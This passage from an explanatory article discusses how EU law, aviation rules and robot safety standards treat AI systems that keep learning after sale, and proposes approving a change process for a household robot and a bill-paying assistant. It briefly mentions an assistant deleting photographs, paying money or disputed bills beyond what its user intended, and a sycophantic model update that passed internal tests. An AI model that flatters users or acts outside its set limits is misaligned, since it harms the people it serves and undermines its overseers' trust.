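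General consumer law would still cover the family. According to Osborne Clarke, manufacturers must keep consumer products safe throughout their intended lifespan and take corrective action when necessary. For products sold after 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules also cover software. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The rules cover the destruction of private data but not purely financial losses, so they could help a user whose assistant deleted the family photographs, but probably not one whose assistant sent money to a stranger.

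### Aircraft and service robots

Aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service. It excludes online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting while it operates, so it would not cover NASA's experimental F-15 controller, whose network changed its weights in flight.

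A manufacturer can still use data from airliners in service to train a new model on the ground, then apply for approval of the change as it would for a new part. Suitably authorised companies can approve minor changes themselves. This procedure suits aviation because the required failure rates are far too low to establish by testing, and nobody could demonstrate them again after each night's learning.

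The 2026 amendment may eventually bring aviation closer to the AI Act. The Commission must now take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules under seven articles of the EU's aviation law. Those requirements include one on feedback loops, so the law provides for aircraft systems that keep learning, even though EASA's 2024 guidance doesn't cover them.

Much of the detail for service robots is in the safety standard ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry at home, and it lists wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards. Its revision had reached the final draft by June 2026. In May 2026, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum objected that the revision sets no limits or test methods for human-robot collaboration.

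Standards are voluntary, but EU law presumes that a machine that meets an officially listed standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If a standard sets no limits or test methods, two manufacturers can both claim to follow it while allowing impacts of very different force. 1X publishes a head injury criterion for NEO, but a buyer can't compare it with a rival's figure unless both companies test the same movement at the same speed against the same dummy.

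The omission is particularly unfortunate for robots that learn. A force limit enforced by the motor electronics holds whatever the robot has learned, so a test of that limit before sale remains useful for years, longer than almost any other evidence about such a robot.

### The rules for the robot and the assistant

In December 2026, the position of the two systems was as follows.

| Rules | Tidying robot | Bill-paying assistant | Who must act after a change |
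|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Don't apply | Don't apply | The device's manufacturer, which needs a new authorisation for significant changes outside the plan |
| AI Act, high-risk requirements | Mostly moved to the machinery rules | Don't apply to paying the user's bills | The provider, or whoever turns the system to a high-risk use |
| Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Applies unless the robot is a household appliance | Doesn't apply | The manufacturer, or a professional who substantially modifies the robot |
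| EASA guidance | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | The holder of the design approval |
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary | Doesn't apply | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU consumer safety and liability law | Applies | Applies at least in part | The manufacturer |

None of these rules requires a new assessment simply because one user's copy has learned something.

### Approve each version, or approve how it changes?

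Regulators could require approval again after every significant change. The best reason is that test results apply only to the version tested. A three-year certificate could remain valid after most of the evidence behind it had stopped applying to the product.

An outside reviewer might also notice what the company has a reason to overlook. OpenAI's sycophantic update passed the company's own tests, so an approved plan that relied on those tests would have allowed it. A plan can cover only the changes its writers foresaw, but learned behaviour often causes trouble by spreading to situations nobody considered, as with the model that talked about goblins.

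Re-approval is slow. If a review took three months, an assistant that learned nightly would have changed about 90 times before the version it started from was approved. If 10,000 assistants each learned separately, reviewing every nightly change would take more than three and a half million reviews a year. In practice, requiring re-approval after every change would mean freezing every system at release.

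Requiring approval for changes could also delay repairs. If Waymo had needed approval for the changes it made on the day of the flood, its cars would have stayed on flood-prone roads while it waited. Manufacturers might keep a known fault because fixing it would restart the review. A frozen system can also become unsafe when its surroundings change, so refusing to approve changes doesn't keep the original approval valid.

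Much of this disagreement comes from treating the product as a single thing. The shield, payment limits, monitors and rollback mechanism rarely need to change and are the same for every user, so strict re-approval of them would add little work. What the system learns inside those limits changes constantly and differs between users, so a regulator can realistically approve only the process. Brecker and colleagues' advice to match how long a certificate lasts to the speed of change would suit what the system learns. A regulator could divide changes as follows.

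| Change | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| The robot learns where this family keeps its towels | Allowed without review |
| The assistant stops asking about routine bills | Allowed if it passes the tests in the approved plan |
| The company raises the assistant's $200 limit | New assessment |
| The company replaces the vision model that finds toddlers | New assessment |
| The robot starts handling medicine | New assessment, or the company blocks it |

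Urgent repairs would need an exception. A company should be able to tighten a limit at once and tell the regulator afterwards, but it should have to wait before loosening one.

This division works only if harmful learning stays within limits that somebody thought to set. Even then, the assistant could learn to pay disputed bills of $90, and the robot could learn to throw away small boxes. A regulator that approves a process accepts some such harms, so it needs reports of them and the power to restrict the approval. California used that power when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not from city streets.

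The EU is moving towards something similar for machinery. By August 2028, the Commission must carry over requirements from the AI Act that include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. If the household robot counts as a household appliance, these duties won't apply to it.
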